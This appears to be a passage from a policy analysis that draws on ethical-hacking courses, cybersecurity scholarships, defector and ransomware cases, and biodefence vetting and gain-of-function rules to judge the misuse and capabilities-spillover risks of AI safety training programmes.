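Trabelsi also looked at the traffic students' laptops sent over the ordinary university network. Just after each class in which students practised an attack in the isolated laboratory, malicious traffic of the same type from their laptops rose considerably. This is fairly convincing evidence that the exercises caused the increases, because one increase might have been a coincidence, but it is hard to think of another cause that would recur after each class.

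It is less clear how much harm the students did. Trabelsi counted packets, the small units in which computers send data, which are a poor guide to the number of students responsible. A rise from 200 malicious packets a day to 2,000 could come from fifty curious students or from one who left a program running all evening. Some may have been testing a friend's laptop with the friend's consent. The traffic data also don't show what these students did after they graduated.

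Trabelsi and McCoey (2016), in *Ethical hacking in information security curricula*, combined such logs with a student survey and concluded that the risk of inappropriate and illegal behaviour was potentially high. They still recommended teaching attack and defence together, with steps to limit misuse and the university's liability. A related chapter, *Teaching Offensive Lab Skills*, also supports this approach and recommends pairing offensive exercises with ethical practice. These researchers deserve credit for publishing a finding that reflected badly on their own courses. However, their recommendation depends on a judgement that the benefit outweighs the risk, and they measured the benefit only by students' performance on the course.

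### How young offenders learn

Evidence from the UK's National Crime Agency suggests that universities are not a major source of the criminal hackers whom the police catch. The agency's *Pathways Into Cyber Crime* (2017) drew on interviews with offenders, its own intelligence and academic studies. According to the BBC's *Free hacking tools 'help young into cyber-crime'*, many offenders started on websites about cheating in computer games or modifying them, then went further with the help of free, easy-to-use tools. They cared less about money than about completing a challenge and impressing their peers. The trade magazine Professional Security reports that the average age in the agency's cybercrime investigations in 2015 was 17, an age at which few people have taken a university course. The average was 37 in its drugs cases and 39 in its fraud cases.

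The agency warned that it had interviewed only a small number of people. Most were people it had caught, and a trained offender is probably harder to catch than a teenager with a downloaded tool. The report is therefore good evidence about amateurs but not about graduates.

The agency's later assessment, *Youth Pathways into Cyber Crime in the UK*, found that the routes had hardly changed, except that it now described young offenders learning from video sites before they reached any forum. A university course therefore adds little to what amateurs can already find for free, so b in the net-effect formula is low for them.

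In 2017 the National Crime Agency suggested that mentors, role models and positive opportunities could deter young people from crime. Its diversion scheme, Cyber Choices, takes referrals of people at risk of offending and shows them legal ways to use their skills. This is a sensible response to offenders who want a challenge more than money. To find out whether it works, the agency would have to compare the later offences of people it helped with those of similar people who were not referred.

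### Professionals who changed sides

Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke had all worked for US intelligence or the US military, where they learned their methods. According to Lawfare, they began as contractors for an American company that provided cyber services to the United Arab Emirates, including offensive intelligence gathering, and kept working on the project when an Emirati company took it over. The operation eventually gave the country's intelligence services remote access to people's phones. Prosecutors said the three men expanded these operations between January 2016 and November 2019, according to SecurityWeek.

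The men settled with the US Justice Department in September 2021, agreeing to pay $1,685,000 and accept limits on their future work, according to HSToday's *Three Former U.S. Intelligence Community and Military Personnel to Pay $1.68M*. In return, prosecutors agreed to drop the charges if the men kept to the terms for three years, an arrangement known as a deferred prosecution agreement. *Lawfare* called such agreements extraordinarily lenient. It also noted that the department had never before charged hacking as a breach of arms export rules, so the law these men broke was less familiar than the law against breaking into a computer for money.

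Ryan Goldberg, Kevin Martin and Angelo Martino worked for companies that help victims of ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays. Goldberg worked for Sygnia and Martin for DigitalMint, according to The Record's *Cyber incident responders who carried out ransomware attacks given 4-year sentences*. In 2023 the three men attacked several American organisations with ransomware themselves. One victim paid about $1.2 million, according to the Justice Department's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced* (2026). The ransomware's operators took a fifth, which left about $320,000 for each man.

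Martino also betrayed five of his employer's clients. He was supposed to negotiate their ransoms down, but criminals paid him to reveal the clients' negotiating plans so that the criminals could demand more. In July 2026 a court sentenced him to 70 months in prison, and investigators have seized $10 million of his assets, according to the Justice Department's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced*. Goldberg and Martin had each received four years in April.

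These cases prove that trained defenders sometimes become attackers, but not how often. Calculating a rate requires the number of people trained and the number of them who offend, and court records contain neither. The Justice Department says its computer-crime section has secured more than 180 convictions since 2020, but that total doesn't separate professionals from everybody else. Nobody knows how many offenders escape, either, and skilled people may well be the best at avoiding capture. If courts convicted three in a million security workers each year, the actual number of offenders would be six if police caught half of them and 600 if they caught one in 200.

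Anyone counting defectors would also have to decide when the three men in the Emirati case became defectors. It could be when they took the contract, when the Emirati company took over, or when their work first broke American law. The CIA had warned of a growing trend of foreign governments hiring former American operatives, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *3 former U.S. officials charged in United Arab Emirates hacking scheme*, and some of those jobs may be legal.

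### Ethics classes, agreements and background checks

Ethics teaching helps most with people who don't realise that they are doing wrong. A teenager who attacks a rival's game server may not know about the Computer Misuse Act, the British law against hacking. The National Crime Agency wants young people to hear about both the Act and the legal uses of their skills. But Martino must have known that selling his clients' secrets to extortionists was wrong, so he would have learned nothing new from a lecture.

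A legal agreement sets out which systems a student may attack and what happens if they go further. It works because permission is the main dividing line in security, where an attack is usually a crime unless the system's owner has authorised it as a test. Signing the agreement removes a student's excuse and gives the university grounds to act, but it won't stop someone who expects to get away with it.

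Background checks find people who have already been in trouble, so they are of little use for a 19-year-old student with no record. They also can't predict what a trusted employee will do after ten years. Baier, Adams and Gericke came from organisations that vet their staff more thoroughly than any university could. Employers can reduce the damage by continuing to check on staff, for instance by not letting any one negotiator control a client's confidential information, but a training programme can't do this with people who have left.

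### A scholarship that requires public service

CyberCorps, a US government scholarship, places obligations on people after they graduate. According to the National Science Foundation's *2025 SFS Biennial Report* (2026), it pays for up to three years of study in cybersecurity. In return, graduates must work in an approved cybersecurity job, usually in the federal government, for as long as the scholarship lasted, and they have 18 months to start. Those who don't complete the service must repay the money, and anything they fail to repay becomes a loan with interest from the date of the award.

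The foundation reports a placement rate of 95.3%, or 4,724 of 4,959 graduates. This leaves out 410 graduates who were still looking for a job. Including them lowers the rate to about 88%.

| Outcome by October 2025 | Graduates |
|---|---|
| Placed in an approved job | 4,724 |
| Still looking | 411 |
| In repayment | 170 |
| Released from the obligation | 64 |

Even 88% is a good record, and only about 3% of graduates had ended up in repayment. The threat of debt probably helps. The Pentagon budgets more than $100,000 a year for each student on a similar scholarship. A graduate who had to repay three years at that rate would owe over $300,000, about three and a half times the average salary of recent CyberCorps graduates. Students who dislike the idea of government work presumably don't apply, so the placement rate doesn't show how many graduates would have chosen it anyway.

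What recipients do after their obligation ends is harder to establish. GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, found that only 32% to 50% of scholarship recipients answered surveys about how long they had stayed in their jobs, too few for reliable results. In a 2024 survey of 440 people who had finished their service at least a year earlier, just under half had left their first position within three years, though some of them had only changed jobs within the same agency. Some people also return to government. Elizabeth Schweinsberg, whom the programme honoured in 2025, spent nine years in security at Facebook and Google before she took a senior technical post at a federal health agency.

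The obligation restricts who employs graduates more than what they do. The National Security Agency, which protects American systems and spies on foreign ones, has hired 846 of them, more than any other employer. Job titles on the foundation's list include "exploitation analyst" and "cyber warfare officer". CyberCorps counts graduates in these jobs as successes because they serve the government, but anyone who wanted the scholarship to produce only defenders would have to check each job.

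### When the government stopped hiring

A service obligation works only if the employer has jobs to offer. From February 2025, as the Trump administration cut the federal workforce, agencies including NASA and the health department withdrew offers to CyberCorps students (Defense One, 2025). Graduates could take some state and local jobs instead, but participants told CyberScoop that these were just as scarce. Although they had met their own commitments, they faced debt because the government wasn't hiring.

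The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) responded in November 2025 by planning to extend the deadlines for large numbers of graduates at once. OPM had not yet moved any scholars into repayment, according to MeriTalk's *OPM, NSF defer job obligations for CyberCorps graduates amid shutdown*. This presumably refers to people affected by the cuts, since 170 others were already in repayment. The programme also stopped enrolling new students in autumn 2025 and resumed in January 2026.

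In February 2026, the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, told students it would have about 100 internships, which they need to meet the scholarship's terms. It cancelled them in April because Congress had not agreed on funding for its parent department. One official apologised to students for putting them through this "two years in a row", according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA cancels CyberCorps summer internship hiring amid DHS shutdown* (2026). CISA continued to hire some graduates for critical posts.

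That month, the personnel agency was confident it would place nearly all eligible participants within a couple of months (CyberScoop, *CISA cancels summer internships for cyber scholarship students amid DHS funding lapse*). In August it told agencies to put technical recruitment at the centre of their staffing plans and set a goal that at least 33% of outside hires be early in their careers (Newhouse, 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*). Without an extension, a student who graduated in May 2025 would have run out of time in November 2026.

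The Pentagon's scholarship met the same problem. *Letter to SecDef re Cyber Service Academy* (2025), published by Senator Gillibrand's office, expresses concern that a hiring freeze would lose most of the programme's graduates to private industry. The government would then have paid to train staff for private companies, as critics say AI safety funders do for the labs.

### What carries over to AI safety training

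Cybersecurity has a big advantage over AI safety because hacking without permission is illegal and usually recognisable. Victims complain, and a court can decide whether the owner gave permission. Capabilities work is legal and well paid, and the lab that owns the model has asked for it. Safety researchers often do it themselves, alongside their safety work or as part of the same project. An agreement not to do capabilities work would have to define it, and the strict and lenient labels show how much reasonable people differ on the definition.

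That makes the Emirati case a better guide to AI safety than the ransomware case. People moved gradually from a lawful American contract into spying for another government, whereas extorting a doctor's surgery takes a deliberate decision. They used the same skills throughout, and the decisive change was who controlled the work. A safety researcher whose team gradually moves from testing a model to improving it is in a similar position. Programmes could prepare fellows for this by asking them to write down, before they take a job, which changes in the work would make them leave. A former mentor could review the list with them each year.

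AI programmes could also copy Trabelsi's method of measuring behaviour soon after each piece of teaching. Capabilities spillover doesn't appear in network logs, but a fellowship could ask fellows which jobs they had applied for before and after an engineering course. If applications to capabilities teams rose after every such course, the programme would have a warning years before any career data was available. Fellows might hide their applications, so the programme would have to collect the answers anonymously.

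The evidence on young offenders supports teaching engineering skills that anyone can learn online, since withholding them would prevent little harm. It gives less support for providing mentors' references or introductions to labs, which people can't get from online videos. Motive is also harder for AI programmes to address. Police can offer a bored teenager a legal challenge in place of an illegal one, but a fellow who joins a pretraining team already has a legal challenge that pays better than safety work.

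A service obligation like CyberCorps's would be hard to apply to AI safety. Safety organisations have too few junior posts, so a fellowship that required two years of safety work could leave graduates unable to find qualifying jobs, like the CyberCorps students. The fellowship would have to secure posts first or accept independent research as service. The threat of repayment would also be weaker, because a lab could easily pay off a new recruit's debt.

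Government is the most promising place to try a scholarship with a service requirement. In 2026 the National Science Foundation renamed its CyberCorps programme CyberAICorps and widened it to include the security of AI systems themselves. It has also paid for the development of six courses on AI and cybersecurity, one of them on alignment. The government can't match the labs' pay, so such a scholarship could bring in people who understand AI systems and whom it would otherwise struggle to hire. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, has recommended that CyberCorps and the government make recipients' hiring more certain and do more to keep them. An AI version would need guaranteed posts from the start, and a rule on whether building more capable AI for the government counts as service.

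## Lessons from training people in dangerous biology

A court can tell a security test from a crime by asking whether the system's owner gave permission. Permission doesn't draw such a clear line in biology, because an authorised experiment can still produce a result that would help someone cause an epidemic. Biologists call this dual-use research, meaning work done for a good purpose that others could use to cause harm.

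To develop a test, vaccine or treatment for a dangerous disease, a laboratory needs people who understand the pathogen and can handle it safely, but the training that gives them these skills also prepares them to misuse it. NSABB's *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009), a report by the US government's advisory board on biosecurity, credits research on the most dangerous pathogens with vaccines and therapies that greatly reduced death rates around the world.

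### The growth of American biodefence

In autumn 2001, somebody posted anthrax spores to two US senators and several news organisations. The government responded by rapidly expanding biodefence research. According to GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009), Congress raised the National Institutes of Health's budget for this work from $53 million in 2001 to about $1.7 billion in 2005.

Much of the work takes place in high-containment laboratories, which meet the top two of four safety levels. The table covers third-level laboratories that had registered with the main federal programme for listed pathogens. Third-level laboratories are far more common than fourth-level ones.

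| | 2004 | 2008 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered laboratories | 415 | 1,362 | +228% |
| Organisations running them | 150 | 242 | +61% |
| People with approved access to listed pathogens | 8,335 | 10,365 | +24% |
| Federal inspectors, including contractors | 25 | 28 | +12% |
| Oversight budget | $14.2 million | $12.1 million | −15% |

Full registration became compulsory only in November 2003, so the counts start in 2004 and miss the first two years of the boom. They are also rough, because an organisation can count either one room or a whole suite as a laboratory, and the staff figure includes maintenance and IT workers.

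Oversight failed to keep up, as the number of laboratories per inspector rose from about 17 to 49. GAO found no evaluation of how this affected the quality of inspections, and no national standards for training laboratory workers. AI safety has a similar problem because the number of mentors grows more slowly than the number of people who need them.

GAO also warned that more laboratories would mean more scientists with dangerous expertise, and perhaps a greater risk from insiders. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2013) later argued that every extra laboratory adds to the national risk of an accident. The White House science office disagreed, and also denied that the number of laboratories had grown. That denial is hard to accept, since registrations had reached 1,495 by 2010, although nobody knew how many unregistered laboratories there were.

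The dispute about risk depends on how much safer each laboratory became. If n laboratories each have a chance p of a serious accident in a year, then:

Chance of at least one accident = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1 in 10,000, the chance is about 4% a year with 415 laboratories and about 13% with 1,362. To keep it at 4%, each laboratory would have to become roughly 70% safer. GAO accepted that modern equipment had reduced the risk, but not that it had offset the growth in the number of laboratories.

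A better defence of the expansion is that a higher accident risk can be worth accepting if the research prevents enough disease. Judging that requires an estimate of how much research the country needs, and GAO complained that nobody had made one. The White House's security staff had rejected putting a single body in charge of such assessments. Kidd's estimate that AI safety needs 9,000 researchers is crude, but American biodefence more than tripled its registered laboratories without even a crude estimate of how many it needed.

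### The anthrax letters

The FBI eventually concluded that the attacker was Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher who had worked for 28 years at the US Army's main laboratory for infectious diseases, where he helped develop an anthrax vaccine. He analysed the contents of the letters for investigators, and in 2003 he received the Defense Department's highest award for civilian staff. He died of a drug overdose in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. In 2010 the Justice Department closed the case, saying that he had acted alone in the attacks, which killed five people and made 17 others ill.

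No court tested this conclusion. A National Academies committee reviewed the FBI's laboratory work and judged that scientific evidence alone could not definitively establish where the anthrax came from (*Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings*, 2011).

Eight of 947 stored samples had all four mutations that investigators had found in the letters, according to CIDRAP's *NRC*, a news report on the review. Seven came from a flask Ivins was responsible for, and the eighth reportedly originated there too, but other staff may have had access to the flask. The FBI replied that it had always relied on the whole investigation, which included Ivins's unexplained late nights in the laboratory around the time of the mailings.

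If the FBI is right about Ivins, the United States responded to an attack by a biodefence researcher by giving thousands more people similar access. But GAO points out that he would be one rogue insider in about 60 years, during which several thousand people had the same opportunity. If 5,000 people had access at any one time, that is one attack per 300,000 person-years. At that rate, the 10,365 people approved in 2008 would produce one attack every 29 years. This estimate is very uncertain because it rests on a single case, and the average gap between attacks could plausibly be as short as five years or longer than a thousand.

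Biodefence and AI safety training risk different kinds of harm. Nearly everyone trained in biodefence does no harm, but one person who misuses the training can kill many others. Perhaps a tenth of an AI safety fellowship's alumni go into capabilities work, and most of them add only a little to a lab's progress.

### Vetting people who handle pathogens

Since 2002, anyone who wants unescorted access to a listed pathogen in the United States has needed clearance based on an FBI check. The rules exclude several groups, including people convicted of serious crimes, users of illegal drugs, anyone reasonably suspected of links to terrorism, and most citizens of countries that sponsor terrorism. In 2009 the FBI repeated the full check every five years, compared names with its databases about every six months, and received an automatic alert if police arrested an approved person. The government later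 shortened the interval between full checks to three years.

Fewer than 1% of applicants had failed the check by then. NSABB took this as evidence that either employers already screen out unsuitable people or the check deters them from applying. Another explanation is that the check tests for the wrong things and would pass a man with 28 years' service, a security clearance and a top award.

Some military and government laboratories also use psychological tests, lie detectors, medical reviews and continuous monitoring by supervisors. Ivins passed a lie-detector test about the attacks. In November 2007 the Army laboratory barred him from its high-containment areas, but GAO notes that he was certified as reliable under the laboratory's staff programme at that time.

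NSABB advised against making such programmes compulsory nationwide. It found very little evidence that the extra tests could identify dangerous insiders, and feared the programmes would drive talented young researchers into other subjects or send the research abroad. They might even increase the danger by isolating the remaining researchers from other scientists. Many of the people it consulted thought the best defence was a workplace where staff feel responsible for one another's conduct and managers pay attention.

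The board's argument about cost is strong, but it doesn't prove that screening fails. GAO recommended that the government evaluate any new reliability programme. It later closed the recommendation as not implemented, saying officials had assessed the burden of the 2012 rules on organisations but not their impact on individual laboratory workers. AI safety programmes are in much the same position, since none had compared its alumni with rejected applicants when Thomas-Walters looked.

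Screening has a mathematical problem that is much more serious in biology than in AI. Suppose a test catches 90% of the people it should catch and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else.

| | Biodefence staff | AI fellowship applicants |
|---|---|---|
| People tested | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| People the test is meant to catch | 1 | 100 |
| Correctly flagged | 0.9 | 90 |
| Wrongly flagged | 500 | 45 |
| Share of flags that are correct | About 0.2% | 67% |

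The test would ruin hundreds of careers in biodefence to find one attacker, whereas in AI two thirds of the people it flagged would go on to capabilities work. But AI programmes have no test nearly this accurate. Answers to MATS's best question about motivation were a poor predictor even of mentors' choices, let alone of later careers.

### Teaching scientists about misuse

In 2004 a committee of the US National Research Council, chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink, recommended that scientific societies teach their members about dual-use risks and their duty to reduce them. Such teaching seemed to be needed. When Malcolm Dando and Brian Rappert ran seminars for life scientists in Britain and elsewhere in the following years, they found that few participants had thought much about the subject.

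Evidence about behaviour is scarcer than evidence about awareness. In a 2009 survey of American life scientists by the National Research Council and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, a minority said that worries about misuse had led them to change their work, for instance by avoiding a project or collaboration. Most of the scientists invited did not reply, the answers were self-reported, and the survey couldn't show whether education had caused the changes.

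iGEM, an international competition in which student teams engineer living cells, combines teaching with enforcement. Teams have to describe the risks of their project, and need permission to use organisms or parts that aren't on an approved list. Experts review the projects, and iGEM can disqualify a team that breaks the rules. This gives students a reason to behave well during the competition, whatever they think of the lessons. It doesn't show how they will behave ten years later in a laboratory that offers no medals.

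No one is likely to prove that a course prevents biological attacks, because attacks are so rare that a country might go decades between them. AI programmes can learn much more from a trial of this kind of teaching, since moves into capabilities work are common enough to count. Their fellows are also choosing between legal jobs, so a persuasive argument has a better chance of changing what they do.

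Even well-trained people may not follow rules that rely on them to report their own mistakes. In 2006 a microbiologist at Texas A&M University, who had long experience with one dangerous bacterium, helped with an experiment on another and caught the disease it causes. She had no training specific to the second bacterium, and GAO suggests her experience may have given her a false sense of security.

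The university was then legally required to tell federal regulators about the infection, but it did not. A watchdog group discovered the infection about a year later in records it had obtained for another purpose. AI safety programmes have no legal duty to report where their alumni go, which is another reason for funders to require grantees to publish this data and to let outsiders check it.

### Paying weapons scientists to do civilian work

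CyberCorps uses the threat of debt to keep graduates in protective jobs. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments instead offered weapons scientists money for peaceful research. The Congressional Research Service (2005) describes how science centres in Moscow and Kyiv, managed by the US State Department, gave scientists and engineers grants to keep them from selling their knowledge.

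*Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that Igor Domaradskij, the former director of a Soviet biological research institute, offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow in March 1992 because he was desperate for work. About 300 scientists from Biopreparat, the organisation behind much of the Soviet biological weapons programme, emigrated to the United States, Europe and elsewhere. Nobody knew how many had gone to countries that might want such weapons.

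The best evidence on whether the grants helped comes from a survey of 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists. Ball and Gerber, in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), found that roughly a fifth said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea or Iran, and that those who had received Western grants were significantly less likely to say so.

This is encouraging but not proof. Grant recipients may already have had more foreign contacts, better prospects or warmer feelings towards the West. Scientists who would consider a job might also never take it, and those who hoped for another grant had an obvious reason to give a reassuring answer. Some people who had thought about leaving were also unlikely to admit it to a stranger, so the true share could be above a fifth.

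Grants also failed to cover every way knowledge could spread. Parrish and Robinson (2000) argue that the problem had shifted from emigrating scientists to domestic institutions that trained foreign specialists. In 1998 the Russian government closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg on national security grounds. A scientist who never left Russia could still pass on what he knew, just as an AI safety fellow who never joins a lab can publish a method the labs use.

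An AI version of these grants would support graduates who can't find a safety job. In the earlier example, a third of 100 such people would otherwise go into capabilities work. Paying all 100 the new MATS stipend of $6,400 a month would cost about $7.7 million a year. If everyone accepted, this would keep 33 people out of capabilities jobs, at $230,000 each. But if labs replaced four fifths of them, the labs would have only about seven fewer staff, at a cost of more than $1.1 million each.

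That is poor value unless the 100 people also do useful safety research, so funders should judge such grants mainly by the research. Western governments could justify their grants more easily. Keeping even one weapons scientist from working for a hostile state could be worth a great deal, and salaries in Russia had fallen so far that a modest grant could compete with the alternatives, whereas a frontier lab can outbid almost any grant.

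### Rules for risky experiments

American policy has recently focused more on which experiments scientists may do. New rules were due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace them within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The replacement came out almost eleven months late, on 28 July 2026 (NIH, *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026).

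The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more harmful in ways that could seriously hurt society. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that earlier rules focused on a limited list of pathogens, while the new ones focus on what the research could lead to.

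Before applying for money, scientists must state in writing whether their project meets or might meet the definition. If it might, their institution must weigh the risks and benefits, and an independent body reviews the case. That body may also audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project carries no such risk. Scientists whose work unexpectedly turns dangerous must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. If they fail to recognise and report it, they can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

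The policy has two large gaps. It only encourages institutions that take no federal money to comply, though ignoring it may count against them if they later apply for federal funding. It also does not cover purely computational research unless a country or organisation of concern is involved. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the government will monitor AI in biology but has not banned its use in hazardous projects. Federal agencies have until mid-January 2027 to publish detailed guidance, so there is no evidence yet on how well the policy works.

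AI safety funders could borrow the basic procedure. A fellow would state at the start whether a project might noticeably help someone build a more powerful model, and an outside expert would review the doubtful cases and a random sample of the rest. This would catch some harmful research by well-meaning people, which no test of character can do. Reviewers would have to work faster than the federal body, which aims to finish within 90 days, because a MATS project lasts only 84.

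Such a rule would have the same first gap as the federal policy, but the gap would be larger. A charitable funder can refuse to pay for a project, but frontier labs fund most of their own research, so a fellow whose idea failed the review could take it to a lab.

### What AI has instead of locked laboratories

Biologists who leave a high-containment laboratory lose access to its pathogens and equipment, though they keep their knowledge. When the Army began to suspect Ivins, it could bar him from the building. Governments can therefore train many people in dangerous biology and still limit what any of them can do alone.

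These controls are incomplete. NSABB notes that most listed pathogens also exist in nature, and that someone can grow a large quantity from a tiny sample, which makes an exact inventory nearly impossible. Nuclear material is easier to guard because it exists in fixed amounts.

The closest equivalents in AI are chips and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Hanna can't train a frontier model at home after her fellowship because she doesn't have billions of dollars' worth of chips. Weights are more like a pathogen, because a thief who gets one copy can make unlimited others. Once a company publishes a model's weights, nobody can take them back.

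But the organisations that critics of field-building worry about have the chips and weights. A biodefence laboratory locks up its pathogens so that staff can't use them to cause harm, whereas a frontier lab gives new engineers access to its chips so that they can make its models more capable. Guarding chips and weights helps against thieves and lone attackers, but it doesn't stop a programme's graduates from using them as employees of a frontier lab.

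Training programmes control a small part of the supply. MATS, for example, could release a fellow's computing budget only after reviewing how the results might be used. That would affect projects during the fellowship but not what fellows do afterwards.

Only a government could use chips to control the labs, for instance by limiting how much computing power they may use for research. In the model Tadepalli uses, halving a lab's research chips would slow its software progress by about a quarter. The cut would affect everyone at the lab, whether or not a safety programme had trained them. But researchers, possibly including former safety fellows, keep finding ways to get better models from the same chips, so a fixed limit would become weaker every year.
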